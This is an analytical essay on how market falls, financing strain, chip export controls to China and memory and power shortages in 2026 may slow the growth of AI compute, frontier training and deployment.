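Companies may keep spending when their share prices fall, and if they do spend less, chip deliveries may not fall by the same amount. The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI* (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost a combined $950 billion in market value in February 2026 after planning to spend about 70% more than in 2025. In October, Alphabet's shares lost nearly $500 billion in value in one day. All four companies kept their spending plans, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

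Chip sales also kept rising while chip companies' shares fell. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reported that by 25 November an index of those shares was more than 43% below its June record. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 25 October was 110% higher than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and the company expected total revenue to rise a further 12% in the next quarter. So far, a forecast that cut compute growth in line with share prices would have been much too low.

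Spending may still fall, because much of it now depends on borrowing. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Smaller companies that rent out AI chips are more exposed. The yield on bonds from one of them, CoreWeave, reached almost 18% in November. These companies and Nvidia's other customers outside the largest cloud companies provided 44% of its data-centre revenue. If the smaller companies lost access to credit, chip sales could fall even if the four giants kept spending.

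Loans that companies have already arranged soften the effect. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's build-out as a test case. Investors had committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's TPUs for the company and would pay it out in about 16 stages as the hardware arrived, with about $24 billion due by summer 2027. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That conclusion is less secure after the autumn, because shares in Broadcom, the chip supplier that guaranteed most of the debt, have since fallen 41% from their 2026 high.

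Chip deliveries might also fall less than spending. Nvidia has committed to buy $203 billion of supplies and capacity in its next financial year, which would give it a reason to cut prices if demand weakened. Its gross margin of about 75% would allow it to do so. If spending and prices both fell 30%, buyers would receive as many chips as before.

Todd argues that past investment has already determined much of the coming growth in compute, so a cut in capital spending might take a couple of years to have an effect. That delay seems right for new data centres but too long for chips. Companies order chips about half a year ahead, and Epoch AI assumes delivered chips take another one or two quarters to start running. A cut in orders could therefore slow the growth of working compute within about a year, and the first models affected would come out some months later.

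A fall in investment would probably hurt frontier capability more than deployment. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a forum post, argues that investors in a bear market would push developers away from ambitious research and towards products that make money. One commenter replied that developers already do what they can to raise revenue, so the main way to improve profits would be to cut R&D. In either case, developers would cut back on research, and customers might even benefit from the chips this frees up. Google is less exposed because its other businesses can fund research, though its negative cash flow shows that there is a limit to how much they can fund.

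### Export controls

Export controls mainly change who gets chips, and only slightly change how many exist. They first reduce the number and speed of the chips that buyers in the targeted country can get. Nvidia's forecast of record revenue assumes no sales of data-centre computing hardware to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). As long as chips are scarce, other customers buy the ones China cannot, so developers elsewhere may gain a little.

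Chinese developers can lose a lot of compute to export controls. At the prices given earlier, $1 billion buys the equivalent of 12,500 H100s in H20s, Nvidia's chip for China, or about 68,000 in B200s. The difference is 5.5x, or about eight months of progress if effective compute grows 12x a year. A constant gap would be a one-time loss, but if the permitted chips stay the same while others give 49% more performance per dollar each year, the controls also slow the growth of compute.

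A rule can stop new chip deliveries as soon as it takes effect, but installed chips keep running, so a restricted developer falls behind gradually. Suppose two developers start with equal stocks and one can buy no more chips. If the other's stock grows 2.5x a year, the restricted developer has 40% as much compute as the other after one year and 16% after two.

China also makes its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Since the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, Horinger is about 27 months behind. One site is weak evidence about a whole country, and export controls may not explain all of the gap.

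Controls may hurt deployment for longer than capability. At Scher's median catch-up rate of 16x a year, a developer with the same 7% of the leader's training compute could match the leader's current model in about a year, although the leader would have a better model by then. Inference efficiency grows only about 3x a year, so the same developer would need almost two and a half years to serve as many users as the leader does today. Both rates are rough. Foreign companies can also run Chinese open-weight models on their own chips, so the controls mostly limit use within China.

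### Shortages of memory and power

A memory shortage first affects chip prices and the number of chips that manufacturers can finish, often within a few months. AI companies can outbid other buyers for a while. In autumn 2026, the AI build-out was taking components from consumer electronics and raising the prices of laptops, game consoles and smartphones, according to *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*, an AFP report published by TechCentral.ie. This is another one-time reallocation, because AI companies cannot buy more than the total memory supply.

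Large buyers can also secure supplies ahead of their rivals. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's purchase commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts. The effect of a shortage therefore depends on which chip designers have contracts.

A memory shortage would probably reduce deployment more than training, because a chip needs memory for every conversation it handles. In the earlier example of a GB200 rack, serving 100 users at once instead of 870 cut output to about a sixth. If a shortage forced manufacturers to put less memory in each chip, providers could lose much of their serving capacity even though the count of H100-equivalents stayed the same.

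According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, providers can set usage limits, send easy questions to a cheaper model (as ChatGPT's automatic mode does), or make a smaller model the default (as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet). Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models and move everyday users to smaller ones. It adds that small models are improving fast enough that these users might not get worse AI than before.

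A power shortage takes effect later in the chain, when companies have chips but nowhere to run them. Existing sites keep their power, so the shortage can take years to have an effect. In November 2026, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity that the United States was due to add in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

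Even a loss of that size would have a modest effect if it happened only once. Suppose the world's stock of compute was due to grow 2.5x in 2028 and every country lost 30% of its additions. The stock would grow 2.05x instead and end the year 18% smaller, a delay of less than three months. Pauses lasting several years would have a far larger effect.

Power shortages are more likely than memory shortages to hold back frontier training, because the largest runs need a great deal of power at one site or a few linked ones, while providers can spread inference over many smaller sites. If OpenAI's power supply stopped growing, it could still expand its compute by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. If efficiency kept improving at its past rate, this would add about 32% a year, far less than OpenAI's past growth of 4x a year.
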